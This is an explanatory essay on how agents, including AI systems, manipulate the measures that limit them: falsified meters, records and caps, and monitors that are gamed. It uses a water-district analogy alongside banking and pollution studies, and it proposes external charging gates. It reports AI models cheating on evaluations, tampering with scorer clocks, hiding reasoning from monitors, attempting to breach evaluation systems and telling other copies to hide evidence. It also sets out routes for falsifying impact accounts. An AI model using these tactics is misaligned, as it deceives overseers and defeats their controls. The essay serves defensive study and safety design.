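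The bias was largest for borrowers that already looked safe. Lowering those estimates saves a bank the most capital, because risk weights rise steeply at low default rates and more slowly at high ones. Among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted a default rate of about 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%. Banks with less capital also reported lower estimates for the same company. This fits the shadow-price argument, since an extra euro of room under the limit is worth more to a bank close to it.

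Banks charged about 8.8% interest on the loans with the lower risk estimates, compared with 7.9% on the others, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky. Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. They don't claim that banks committed fraud. Estimates for existing loans didn't drop when a portfolio moved over, and the errors were concentrated in new lending. There is a possible innocent explanation: the bank with the most optimistic model tends to offer the best terms and win the borrower, so the register fills up with estimates that are too low. The higher interest rates suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, but it could lower the average without anyone altering an estimate.

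Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States by a different method. Several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk. Among fifteen banks studied between 2010 and 2013, those with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. Over a whole portfolio, the gap could reach one percentage point. It was concentrated among privately held borrowers, where there is less public information and more room for judgement. The study compares the banks' estimates with one another, not with actual defaults, so it doesn't show whether the low estimates were wrong or the high ones too cautious. But the low-capital banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, which suggests that they contained less information.

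Regulators have since tightened the rules. Baena (2023) reports in *Do capital requirements really reduce the riskiness of banks* that the European Central Bank reviewed the models of 65 large lenders and found more than 5,800 deficiencies. The bank's decisions raised risk-weighted assets under the models by €275 billion, or 12%. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models across the EU in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, the models' default estimates were inconsistent with actual defaults for 3% to 16.7% of lending to small and medium-sized companies, depending on the test, and the share was falling. Correcting the models would lower banks' main capital ratio by at most 0.1 percentage points. The problem now seems much smaller than it was in Germany, although the German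 and EU studies cover different loans and measure error differently.

### When the category is unclear

Exposing the German banks took a large sample. If a bank puts the chance of default at 1% and the borrower defaults, the estimate may still have been reasonable. Distinguishing a true default rate of 2.59% from a forecast of 1.76% with ordinary statistical confidence takes about a thousand loans, and more if defaults come in waves. Honest banks also reach different estimates. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, trace disagreements about the same borrower to different models and private information as well as to incentives.

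A water district might have to decide a single question without such a record. Suppose the agent argues that 30% of the extra water it pumps drains back into the aquifer, so the charge rate should be 0.7 instead of 1. The argument is sensible, and on some soils it would be right. The lower rate would also let the agent draw 143 extra units instead of 100 and gain about 1,650 a week. An honest agent could send the district the same letter and measurements as a self-serving one.

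The district can check the hydrology without knowing the agent's motive, but it may not hear the arguments for counting more impact. Suppose it counts each of ten effects as 10 units, when five should count as 9 and five as 11. The total of 100 is correct. If the agent points out only the five overestimates and the district corrects them, the total falls to 95. This gives the agent five units of room it shouldn't have, even though every correction was justified. The district could reduce this bias by requiring the agent to report underestimates too, or by reviewing related estimates whenever it reviews one.

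The district can also compare what the agent reports with the figures it uses for its own work. The agent needs to know how much water drains past the roots to water a crop properly. If it plans its irrigation on 10% but reports 30%, the district has good reason to doubt the report. Behn and colleagues' comparison with interest rates works the same way. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) now compares the default estimates that banks use for capital with those in their accounts. For one large group of company loans, the typical bank's accounting estimate was about 81% of its capital estimate. If banks were understating only their capital estimates, their accounting estimates should be the higher of the two. But the rules add safety margins to the capital estimates, and banks also have a reason to keep accounting estimates low, because this raises reported profit. An agent that expected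 the comparison could also falsify both figures, though planning with the wrong one would reduce its harvest.

### Fixed lists, residual categories and judgement

A fixed list gives an agent little room to dispute how its actions are classified. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes software that classifies everything an AI agent does as reversible or irreversible. Sending an email or posting in a public channel is irreversible, and a database change that the software can roll back is reversible. But this treats very different effects alike, since an email about lunch and an email that leaks a customer list are both irreversible. An agent could therefore replace an action with a more harmful one from the same class. Similarly, a model by Santos and a co-author (2018) shows that when capital requirements depend on credit ratings, some banks do best by picking the loans within a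 rating that are most exposed to a general downturn.

A finer list reduces this error but has more boundaries to dispute. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those that can be undone exactly, those that can only be compensated for at a cost, and those that can't be put right at all. Cancelling an order for a fee belongs in the third class, but an agent that gets it placed in the second will look almost harmless.

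Any list will also miss some effects. These fall into a residual category, and the rate charged for that category determines which mistakes follow. If unlisted effects carry no charge, the agent drains the pond. Mohammadi's software instead identifies each effect without relying on the agent's label, and charges an unrecognised one at the highest rate among the classes that might fit. If the district charged two units of allowance for every unlisted unit of water, the agent would leave the pond alone. But it would also pump from the aquifer rather than collect clean rainwater from the barn roof, because roof water isn't on the list either.

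Case-by-case judgement can take the roof and the soil into account, but the agent can try to persuade whoever is judging. German banks that could estimate more of the inputs themselves had lower risk weights and higher losses, although Behn and colleagues had too little data to confirm this in their stricter tests. They conclude that simpler rules with less discretion may work better, and they doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those too. They don't weigh this against the drawback of simpler rules, which require as much capital for a loan to a safe company as for a loan to a risky one.

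As a compromise, the later Basel III rules let banks keep their models but set minimum estimates of default risk and limit how far the resulting capital can fall below the standard requirement. A district could do the same by letting agents argue for a lower charge rate on water, but never below 0.8. A farm where 30% of the water does drain back would then get 125 extra units instead of the 143 it should have. A farm that invented the 30% would also get 125, which is 25 more than it should have, rather than 43 more without the floor.

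## Tampering with the meter, the record or the limit

A minimum charge rate stops the irrigation agent from arguing its rate down to zero, but the district still multiplies that rate by a recorded amount of water. If the recorded amount is too low, the agent gets extra water whatever the rate. It also gets extra water if the amount is right but the district's software compares it with the wrong cap.

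Suppose a flow meter on the farm measures the water, a database at the water district stores the weekly totals, and a settings file holds the limit. To draw 310 units when the limit is 300, the agent needs to falsify the value in only one of these places.

### Where the false number sits

To change what the meter reads, the agent needs access to the meter or the pipe it sits on. A software agent could get this access remotely if the meter accepts calibration commands over the same network as the pumps. To hide 10 units out of 310, the meter has to read about 3% low, which could pass for wear. Comparing records won't expose the change, because every copy of the figure comes from the same false reading. The physical evidence is that the pump has used enough electricity to lift 310 units and the aquifer has lost 310.

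To change the stored record, the agent needs permission to write to the database, or it has to handle the reading on its way there. The meter still has the true figure. If the meter keeps a running total and the agent enters 300 units a week while drawing 310, after ten weeks the database will show 3,000 units and the dial 3,100. Anyone who visits the farm can compare the two. A log of edits to the database would also help expose the change, as long as the agent can't edit the log. But if the agent reports the readings itself, the false number is the original entry, so the log contains no edit.

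To change the limit, the agent needs write access to the settings file. The meter and the record stay correct, but anyone who remembers that the district set the cap at 100 will see that the stored cap of 110 is wrong. If the agent restores the old cap afterwards, the record shows 110 units counted against a cap of 100, so the agent would have to falsify the record too. A cap is easier to protect than a stream of readings, because it is one number that rarely changes and the district can keep a copy elsewhere.

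### Polluters who know when the meter is running

The agent may not need to tamper with anything if it knows when the district reads the meter. Suppose the district measures use on one fixed day a week and multiplies that figure by seven. The agent draws about 43 units on that day and 53 on each of the others. Every reading is accurate, but the record shows 300 units for the week when the farm used 360.

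American cities have had a similar opportunity. Under the Clean Air Act, many stations measured particle pollution only once every six days, on a schedule known in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data and found that the air over monitored areas was on average about 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days. A six-day cycle moves through all the days of the week, so differences between weekdays and weekends cancel out. The gap was largest in high-pollution periods, when a city risked breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may have helped to coordinate the reductions.

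The error can be much larger when the regulated party runs the monitor. Chinese cities used to report their own air quality to a central government that judged local officials partly by the results. The central government then introduced monitors that sent in their readings automatically. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared each city's figures just before and after the switch. Reported concentrations of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Different instruments might explain some of the jump, but actual pollution is unlikely to have risen that much on the day of the switch.

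### When the agent's own model is the meter

In the early impact proposals, the agent predicts its own impact, so its model of the world is the meter. Naiff and Goel point out that the same model also supplies the baseline. The agent can therefore gain by changing its model so that its impact looks low, whatever it does to the real world.

They expect the incentive to tamper with an impact estimate to be even stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal. An agent that fakes its reward may achieve nothing beyond a good signal, while one that fakes its impact estimate is free to do more in the real world, which is useful for almost any goal.

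Suppose the district measures the fall in the aquifer by what the agent's model predicts. If the model underestimates the fall by 20%, the agent can draw 125 extra units instead of 100, and its week is worth about 12,190 rather than 11,000. The agent loses nothing from this error, because this week's crop growth doesn't depend on the state of the aquifer. If the model were wrong about everything, the agent would lose more than it gained, because it needs accurate predictions to grow a crop.

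The error can also arise without a deliberate change. If developers train the whole system to produce valuable harvests, versions that underestimate the aquifer's decline will do better, and nothing in the training corrects them. Even an unbiased model can let through plans that exceed the cap, because the agent searches for plans that appear to fit. Suppose the agent considers ten plans that would each use 110 units of allowance, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 units. Each plan has a 16% chance of appearing to fit under the cap of 100. If the errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one plan appears to fit, and the agent will pick one that does.

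Naiff and Goel worry that an agent's idea of low impact will drift away from the human one as its model improves. They compare this to a person who loses their faith and no longer thinks of private blasphemy as a serious act. An irrigation agent might at first model the aquifer as a single body of water, then discover that it has two layers. If the variable for the aquifer's level now tracks only the upper layer, the agent can drain the lower one without penalty.

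The district can detect a biased forecast by comparing it with the measured outcome. Suppose the agent predicts a fall of 100 units each week and the true fall is 125. Even if the district's measurements vary by about 20 units from week to week, the gap would probably stand out in a four-week average. This check works only for effects that show up soon. If the agent's model is wrong about how the stream will be in thirty years, the district will find out too late.

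An agent also might not want to bias its model. If it evaluated the change with its current, accurate model, it would foresee the extra water it was going to draw and count it as impact. Designers have tried to use this to build objectives under which an agent gains nothing by tampering. Naiff and Goel found very little research on how this problem affects impact limits, although they consider it as important as the choice of baseline.

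### A simulator with the feedback inside it

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers can't study tampering in most simulators, because the rewards arrive through a channel that the agent's actions can't affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a simulator built at DeepMind, removes that channel and stores the feedback in ordinary objects in the same three-dimensional room as the agent.

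Each number is the distance between two blocks, a base block and an offset block. When a new reward arrives, the simulator puts the offset block at the right distance from the base block's original position. When the agent reads the reward, the simulator uses the blocks' current positions. If the agent has pushed the offset block, the reading is wrong until the next reward resets it, as if someone had altered one week's entry in the district's database. If the agent has pushed the base block, all later readings are wrong by the same amount, as if someone had shifted the zero on the flow meter.

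Kumar and colleagues describe this with a corruption function, c. If the true feedback is D, the agent receives

D′ = c(S, K, D)

where S is the state of the world when the feedback arrives and K is any question the agent asked. Ordinary simulators assume that D′ always equals D. In REALab the agent can change S by moving the blocks, and so it can change D′. The experimenters can see both the value written to the blocks and the value the agent read, and the difference measures the corruption. It corresponds to the gap between the true and recorded amounts of water, y − ŷ.

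Kumar and colleagues report on three kinds of agent in a task where small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. An agent trained to maximise the reward it read from movable blocks ignored the apples and carried the blocks away, because moving a block changed the reading by much more than an apple did. An agent trained to copy a demonstrator, whose actions also reached it through a movable object, gathered apples and left the object alone. An agent that received a rating for each action, and always chose the action with the best immediate rating, gathered apples until one of them brought it right next to a block, then picked up the block and carried it around.

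The agent that followed ratings tampered only where a single move was enough, so the layout of the room mattered as well as the training. Kumar and colleagues argue that agents are more likely to tamper, even by accident, when the feedback mechanism is made of things they must handle to do their task. An example is an irrigation agent that controls the pumps through the same computer as the meter. They add that agents issuing high-level commands may be only one action away from tampering, because one command can start a long sequence of steps.

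These results describe behaviour in a simple game without giving rates, and the agents tampered with rewards rather than with an impact limit. The corruption measure also doesn't separate agents that exploit the blocks from agents that bump into them. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each design with a baseline agent and checking how well it does its real task.

Outside a simulator, people may not know the true value of what they are measuring. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a trading firm and subtly alters how the firm's profits are calculated. The firm believes its assets are worth $1 million, but they would sell for $10. Regularly selling everything would reveal this but would cost too much. A record of environmental harm has the same weakness if checking an entry requires digging up a field.

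### The AI Scientist's time limit

In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist had tried to change a limit on its own work. The system uses language models to think up machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and produce a paper. In one run, the experiments hit a time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit rather than make the code faster. In another run, it edited a script so that the script launched itself repeatedly.

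Some commentators took this as an AI system grabbing resources. Readers who examined the released code objected that the system had probably stayed within its assignment. Its job at that stage was to edit an experiment file repeatedly, and the time limit appears to have been in that file. In the released version, the limit that actually stops a run is in a separate program that the AI Scientist can't edit. The released instructions don't mention the time limit. The system also stated its plan, writing that a run had timed out after 7,200 seconds and that it should raise the limit or find another way to handle timeouts.

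The objection seems right, but it isn't conclusive, because the incident apparently involved an earlier version of the code that the critics couldn't inspect. If it is right, the incident is as if the district had asked the irrigation agent to improve the settings file and the agent had raised a cap it found there. This is poor evidence of a wish to escape limits, but it does suggest that a designer shouldn't store a cap in a file the agent is supposed to edit, whatever the agent's motives. Sakana AI itself recommended sandboxing, which means isolating the system from the rest of the computer.

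### Cheating on scored tasks

Stronger evidence comes from tests in which models understood, at least some of the time, that they were breaking the rules. A score records how well an agent did, and an impact account records how much it disturbed. The agent can gain by changing either number without changing the performance or disturbance that the number is supposed to measure.

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gives them programming and research tasks that software scores. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%), including all 21 runs of one task. The closest case to tampering with a meter was on a task that rewarded fast code, where o3 cheated in 6 of 24 runs,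 either by interfering with the scorer's clock or by copying the scorer's answer.

METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring program there, though those tasks were also harder. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. On other tasks, it reliably thought that its cheating was acceptable. Instructions not to cheat had almost no effect. When METR presented a task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs, although METR couldn't rule out that the model realized the story was false. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small independent replication, found that o3 cheated in 10 of 10 runs, and in 3 of 10 after an instruction with more detail about the situation.

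Of the people who tried METR's tasks for money, METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clocks late, which a few did.

Government evaluators have found the same behaviour. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the centre's old test logs in 2025. Models had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the logs on one security benchmark and at least 4.8% on another. The UK's AI Security Institute later tested five models on hacking exercises with explicit limits, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These rates include failed attempts,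 so they aren't comparable with the American ones.

A setup mistake made one of AISI's exercises impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside internet service, and triggered a security alert. AISI thinks the attempt could have worked against weaker defences. Models have the most to gain from cheating on impossible tasks, because honest work can't succeed. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic deliberately built impossible versions of common benchmarks. According to NIST, the American standards agency, some leading models cheated on them in most cases. More capable models generally cheated more often in that study, but AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks the details of training matter more.

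Cheating can ruin a measurement even when the evaluators catch it. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of the programming tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs that involved cheating are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable. A water district could likewise know that the agent had interfered with the meter but not how much water it had drawn.

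### Has any agent altered an account of its impact?

All these cases concern scores or time limits, and there seems to be no documented case of an AI agent altering a record of its own impact. This is only weakly reassuring, because hardly anyone uses such a record to limit agents. It also isn't clear that agents that cheat on tests would cheat on an impact limit. METR notes that its scored tasks probably resemble the ones on which developers train models to get high scores, and a limit on harm might be less familiar to them.

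The evidence on tampering with logs and other records is mixed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent in the 44 cases took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from logs. But the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR during testing of GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. R&D World also mentions a case, documented by Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos Preview created a workaround that erased itself.

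A METR researcher tested existing monitors by playing the part of the AI. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have raised the alarm almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concludes that disabling monitors would be very hard for current models.

That conclusion depends on models planning such an attack in reasoning that the monitors can read. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cheating cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant step in 87%. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Disabling a monitor probably takes more planning than the shortcuts AISI caught, so the reasoning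 might reveal more, but nobody has shown this.

METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor misses, and prefers to use each detected case to repair the scoring program. If the district catches its agent changing the meter's calibration, it should therefore remove the agent's access to the meter before trying to train the agent not to do it. METR would also be more worried if future models suddenly showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

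Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, conjecture that more capable agents will have more reason to undermine the evaluation itself. In their model, an agent divides its effort between doing the work and making the work harder to assess. A weak agent puts all its effort into the work, where the first efforts bring the largest returns. As its capability grows, further effort on the work brings smaller returns, and past some threshold it gains more by spending some effort on weakening the evaluation. People could then be worse off with the more capable agent.

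Wang and Huang say they haven't proved this. Their sketch also has no sanction for an agent that gets caught, and a large enough sanction could keep manipulation unprofitable. But the agent they describe produces results that are hard to judge rather than altering the evaluator's code, so there may be nothing to punish. For example, without touching the meter, the database or the settings file, an irrigation agent could route water through so many valves and storage tanks that the district could no longer tell how much had come from the aquifer.

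## Charging and auditing impact outside the agent

Most of the manipulations so far depend on the agent supplying a number or having access to where it is stored. The water district could remove that access by putting its own controller between the irrigation agent and the pump. Instead of opening valves itself, the agent would send the controller a proposal, such as an hour of water through valve 3. The controller would classify the effect, calculate how much impact to count against the agent's limit, check that enough of the limit remained, and only then open the valve.

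Some AI systems already run under spending limits of this kind. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a research environment in which AI agents try to improve other AI models using paid services for training, testing and computing. Each run in the main experiments has a budget of $500. Before a service does any work, it checks the remaining balance with a separate authorization program. Afterwards it reports the cost to that program, which keeps an itemised ledger. When the money runs out, the services refuse further work and stop any training in progress. The agent can see its balance but doesn't hold the passwords to the underlying services. It also can't approve extensions to its own budget, unlike Ramp's coding agent, which could and nearly always did.

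A budget also has to hold when an agent passes work to other agents. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) requires an agent to give its helpers part of its own allowance, so creating helpers never increases the total. It enforces this in software because language models often overrun a tight budget that appears only in their instructions. Threatening penalties wouldn't work well either, since most such agents exist only for a single task.

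### Pricing a loss before it happens

Money is easy to count because the service records what it charged. An impact account needs a charge for damage that may not occur. Mohammadi's irreversibility budget, a running account for a whole fleet of agents, sets this charge before each action takes effect.

The software first classifies each action by the tool used and the form of the request, so an agent can't declare a non-refundable payment refundable. It charges an unrecognised action at the highest rate that might apply.

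The software then looks up the charge. Let L be the residual loss, which is what the company would still lose after any refund, recovery or cancellation. The charge c is a high quantile of L, meaning an amount that L stays below with a high probability γ:

P(L ≤ c) = γ

In Mohammadi's simulation, γ is 95% and the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average. The expected residual loss on a $10,000 order is therefore $2,500, but the charge is $5,200, because the company loses more than that in only 5% of cases.

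Next, the software reserves the charge. Every action counts against several nested accounts: the agent's own, that of the workflow it belongs to, and that of the organisation that owns them all. The action may go ahead only if, in each of these accounts,

reserved + committed + c ≤ B

where "committed" covers actions already taken and "reserved" covers those still under way. The software does all the checks and reservations in a single step, so two agents can't both spend the last of the same account. If the district ran such a system, an agent with 20 units left would still have to wait when all the farms on the aquifer had only 5 left between them. The charge goes back to the accounts if the agent cancels the action or a later remedy succeeds.

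When an action would exceed the cap B, the agent can ask a separate authority for an exception, which is recorded separately as described in the first section. The exception leaves B unchanged for later proposals, which limits what the agent can gain by misleading the authority. Raising the cap by ten units was worth 550 to the irrigation agent in every week that the increase lasted, while an exception for ten units is worth 550 once.

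### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi tested the design in a simulation of 50 agents that order supplies for one company. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it orders, and the company tolerates a total residual loss of $250,000. During 50 of the 1,000 time steps in a simulated period, news of rising prices makes every agent a hundred times more likely to propose a purchase.

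With only the separate limits, total exposure exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, although every purchase was within the rules. With the shared account, total exposure never exceeded the tolerance and averaged 0.48 times that amount. The 0.48 figure follows from the prices, since a full account holds $250,000 in charges and the expected loss is 25 cents for every 52 cents charged.

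The difference grows with the number of agents. Under separate limits alone, ten agents stayed within the tolerance, but a thousand reached 48 times the tolerance. The shared account kept exposure near 0.48 times the tolerance at every group size. Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker that halts all purchases once the measured loss reaches the tolerance. The company ended slightly over the tolerance when losses were measured instantly, and at 2.2 times the tolerance when the measurement came 50 steps late, because by then it could no longer undo the purchases.

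The software guarantees only that the recorded charges stay within B. Real losses stay within the tolerance only if the charges are right, and Mohammadi tested three ways they could be wrong.

When every charge was half the correct amount, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs. Using up the budget then meant an expected loss of about 96% of the tolerance, so a loss slightly above the expected one was enough to exceed it. Doubling the budget instead of halving the charges gave almost the same result, 33%, which is consistent with the accounting rule in the first section.

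When colluding agents got final transfers classified as refundable, they moved about $1 million, and the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs. With honest classification, the same attack was limited to $459,000, even if the agents split the money into very small transfers.

The company exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs when the event that triggered the purchases also made them harder to reverse. The average recovery fell from 75% to 25% for all the purchases at the same time, so each dollar charged corresponded to $1.44 of expected loss. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if the software detected the change almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, the company still exceeded its tolerance in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than never detecting the change.

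Correlated behaviour is probably common among AI agents, because many of them react to the same information in the same way. Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks. In one, a single planted instruction led, on average, 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same external action. That benchmark tests whether such instructions can hijack agents, so the share is likely to be lower in ordinary work. The other benchmark had no planted instructions, but the action still depended much more on the task than on which agent was doing it.

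The simulation favours the design because, apart from the deliberate errors, the charges come from the same probability distribution that generates the losses. A real authority would have to estimate that distribution from experience, and it might have very little experience of rare kinds of damage.

### An insurance contract for each action

Hao-Hsuan Chen, a researcher in risk management and insurance, proposes a similar gate in several preprints. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, prices each action against a safe alternative that the contract names in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email:

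charge = ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe alternative)

Here ρ turns an uncertain loss into a single number that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The comparison works like the stepwise baseline, except that it covers losses up to the end of the contract, so an agent that leaves a valve open is also charged for the water that flows out later.

The software sorts actions into seven classes. A class determines what happens when the agent can't afford the charge.

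| Class | Example | If the charge doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | View an order | No charge; the action runs |
| Add a record | Save an internal note | No charge; the action runs |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon | No charge; the action runs |
| Reversible change | Edit an address | The software records the proposed change |
| Destructive change | Purge an account's history | The software logs the proposal |
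| Large payment | Issue a refund | A person has to approve a draft |
| Outside commitment | Email a customer | A person takes over |

Actions in the same class can have different charges, so a $50,000 refund uses more of the agent's impact budget than a $5,000 one. The threshold between small and large payments is public and fixed. If it rose when the agent had plenty of budget left, the agent could make large refunds without being charged. An agent could still try to split a large refund into small ones, so the software must also detect when several payments belong to the same refund.

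The agent never holds the password to the database or the payment system. If an action's charge fits within the impact limit, the software reserves that amount and issues a token. The token works only for that action, up to the reserved amount, and only while the relevant records stay the same. If they change, the software has to recalculate the charge or fall back on the safe alternative.

In a test with three language models and a real database, the gate prevented all losses at a low budget. The models differed in how many more charged actions they proposed after a refusal. A persistent model gives the gate more chances to fail, but persistence isn't evidence of manipulation, since an agent with an unfinished task has good reason to try something else.

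### When splitting an action saves nothing

The charge for an action can depend on how much the agent has already done. Let E be the running total and Φ(E) the total charge for that amount. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, sets the charge for an action that adds ΔE to the total at

Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E)

When the charges for several actions are summed, each intermediate value of Φ is added once and subtracted once, so the total is Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, however the agent divides the work. Suppose the district used Φ(E) = E²/100 for E units of extra water. A single draw of 100 units would use 100 units of allowance. Ten draws of 10 units would use 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 units of allowance, which also add up to 100.

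The proof takes a line of algebra, but its assumptions are hard to meet. The actions must fall within one "underwriting boundary", Chen's term for a set of actions that share an account. The software has to observe every addition to the total and record it before pricing the next action. The expected loss may depend on the total and on outside conditions, but not on the order or timing of the actions. On the farm, the last assumption would fail if drawing 100 units in an hour did more damage than drawing them over a week.

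Finally, it must be impossible to reset the account by opening a new session, renaming an action or going through another agent. Chen warns that simple designs fail this condition by default. If the district started a new account for each purpose, the agent could take 10 units for frost protection, 10 for seedlings, 10 for cleaning equipment, and so on. The charge for each draw would be only 1, so the agent could take all 160 units it wants for a total charge of 16. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes such resets are impossible. A flat charge per unit would remove the saving from splitting draws, but the agent would still gain if each new account came with its own budget.

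Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, extends the result to several boundaries. In one example, a company's customer-service agent makes $1,000 in refunds through ten accounts. If the contract charges 50% of each account's refunds above $100, the company pays nothing when the agent refunds $100 from each account. If the contract instead charges 50% of the total across all accounts under common control, the company pays $500 however the refunds are divided.

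The insurer then needs to know which accounts belong together, and Chen makes this another condition of the theorem. Insurers' rules about related companies could help. But the farm doesn't control the neighbour in the earlier example, who sold it water from the same aquifer, so adding up the farm's own accounts would not catch the sale.

Another of Chen's theorems covers the whole budget. Suppose the software allows an action only when a cautious upper estimate of its charge fits within the remaining budget, and then subtracts that estimate. If there is a 95% chance that all the estimates are high enough, there is at least a 95% chance that the true charges stay within the original budget. But the agent chooses its actions after seeing which ones fit, so it may end up with those whose charges the model underestimates, as with the ten plans in the section on tampering. Chen notes that standard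 calibration methods generally fail when the agent's choices depend on the estimates, and leaves the adversarial case unproved.

### Five ways for an operator to pay less

The strategic party in Chen's analysis is the operator, the company that deploys the agent and pays the charges. Chen considers five ways the operator could lower its bill. It could split an action within one account, choose the safe alternative after seeing the charge, or spread its actions over several accounts. It could also use a model whose garbled requests never get priced, or declare a reliable model and run a less reliable one. The telescoping sum counters splitting, naming the safe alternative in advance counters choosing it after the charge, and adding up the accounts counters spreading. Garbled requests and false declarations need further rules.

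If a contract doesn't charge for garbled requests, an unreliable model looks safe and cheap, because a request that the software can't read does no damage. In one test, the model Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid requests about 36% of the time, and in an earlier pilot it did so in all six runs. Chen proposes charging an ambiguous request at the price of its most expensive plausible reading, plus a fee for passing it to a person. With the pilot's failure rate and assumed business values, the operator would lose about 5,782 per step with a reliable model but only 500 with the broken one. A fee of about 5,282 for each failure removes the broken model's advantage.

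At these prices, the operator loses money with either model because the average charge, about 7,131, is roughly five times the actual loss from a destructive action. It would more likely refuse the contract altogether. Chen's later theorems on participation assume that, before any premium, operators are no worse off under the contract than without it. This example doesn't seem to meet that assumption unless refusing would cost the operator even more.

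The penalty for declaring the wrong model is calculated in the same way as the sanctions in the second section. If misreporting saves the operator $200 and the insurer detects it 30% of the time, the penalty has to be at least $200/0.3, or about $667. Chen points out that no finite penalty deters misreporting if detection is impossible.

Not all the results for a company apply to an AI agent that wants a looser impact limit. The algebra for splitting holds whoever does the splitting, but the fees and penalties work only on a party that cares about paying them, and the agent's objective may include only the harvest. An operator may also be satisfied with the contract while its agent looks for ways around it. Chen states that a contract can prevent manipulation by the operator and still allow safety failures. The analysis also leaves out other attacks by the operator, such as influencing the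 data the insurer uses to calibrate the charges.

### Who chooses the auditor

Whoever checks the charges and the records can also have reasons to be lenient. Mohammadi's design bases charges on a specification for each tool, and Mohammadi acknowledges that a charge is only as trustworthy as the specification's author and auditor. A company that sells tools would probably want low charges, because agents under an impact limit could then use its products more.

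Good experimental evidence on this problem comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, and could hire a different one the following year.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year field experiment that changed these arrangements for some plants. Of 473 plants, 240 stayed in the old system. For the other 233, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated a random 20% of these auditors' checks, and in the second year the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The researchers measured how truthful the reports were by comparing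 them with repeat measurements taken soon afterwards. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of social policies, both sets of measurements used the same technology and standard procedures.

Under the old system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The new system made the reports more truthful. Falsely favourable audits were 80% less common under it, according to Harvard Business School's summary of *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*.

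*Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that the state used the information to enforce its pollution laws, and that within six months air and water pollution were significantly lower at the plants with the new audits. Duflo and colleagues changed how the state chose, paid and checked the auditors, but not the legal limits. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator issued new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment of auditors.

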